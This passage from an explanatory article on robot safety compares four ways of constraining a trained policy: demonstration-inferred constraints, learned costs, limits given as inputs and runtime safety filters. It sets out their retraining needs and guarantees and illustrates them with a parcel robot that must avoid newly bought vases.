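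The constraints also have to be formulas in quantities that the robot can measure or calculate at that moment. Limits on joint angles are easy to write this way, and a rule about avoiding a vase is possible if a camera can locate the vase reliably. "Be gentle with patients" can't be written this way. Neither can a limit of one collision in 20 trips, because the filter checks each moment separately.

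### What the designer can still change

The table compares the four approaches for a designer whose policy has finished training.

| Approach | What can change without retraining | Data or model required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints from demonstrations | Nothing | Safe, nearly optimal demonstrations, a known reward, and a simulator or learned model | None that the inferred constraint is the intended one |
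| Costs from judgements | Nothing | Human labels, or written questions and a model to score them | At best, a limit on the average learned cost |
| Limit as an input | The number | A fixed cost formula and data at several limits | A bound on the excess, under assumptions that are hard to check |
| Runtime filter | The number and the kind of constraint | A model of the robot's motion and measurable quantities | Every limit at every step, if the model is accurate and a solution exists |

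Suppose the owner of the parcel robot buys a display of vases a month after training. Adjusting the robot's collision limit won't protect them unless hitting a vase already counted as a collision. Demonstrations or new labels would teach the robot to avoid the display, but would require another training run. A filter could protect the vases the same day, if the robot can see them. But the policy would still steer the robot toward the route past the display, and the robot might keep pushing against the filter instead of going around. Unlike SafeVLA, *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to a finished vision-language-action model, because retraining such a large network is expensive.

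The approaches can also be combined. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes how to infer from demonstrations which states an expert avoids, and how to turn the result into a function that a runtime filter can enforce. The designer then doesn't have to write the constraint as a formula or retrain the policy. However, the filter would enforce a wrongly inferred constraint as strictly as a correct one, and would let the robot into any loading bay that the demonstrations left open.
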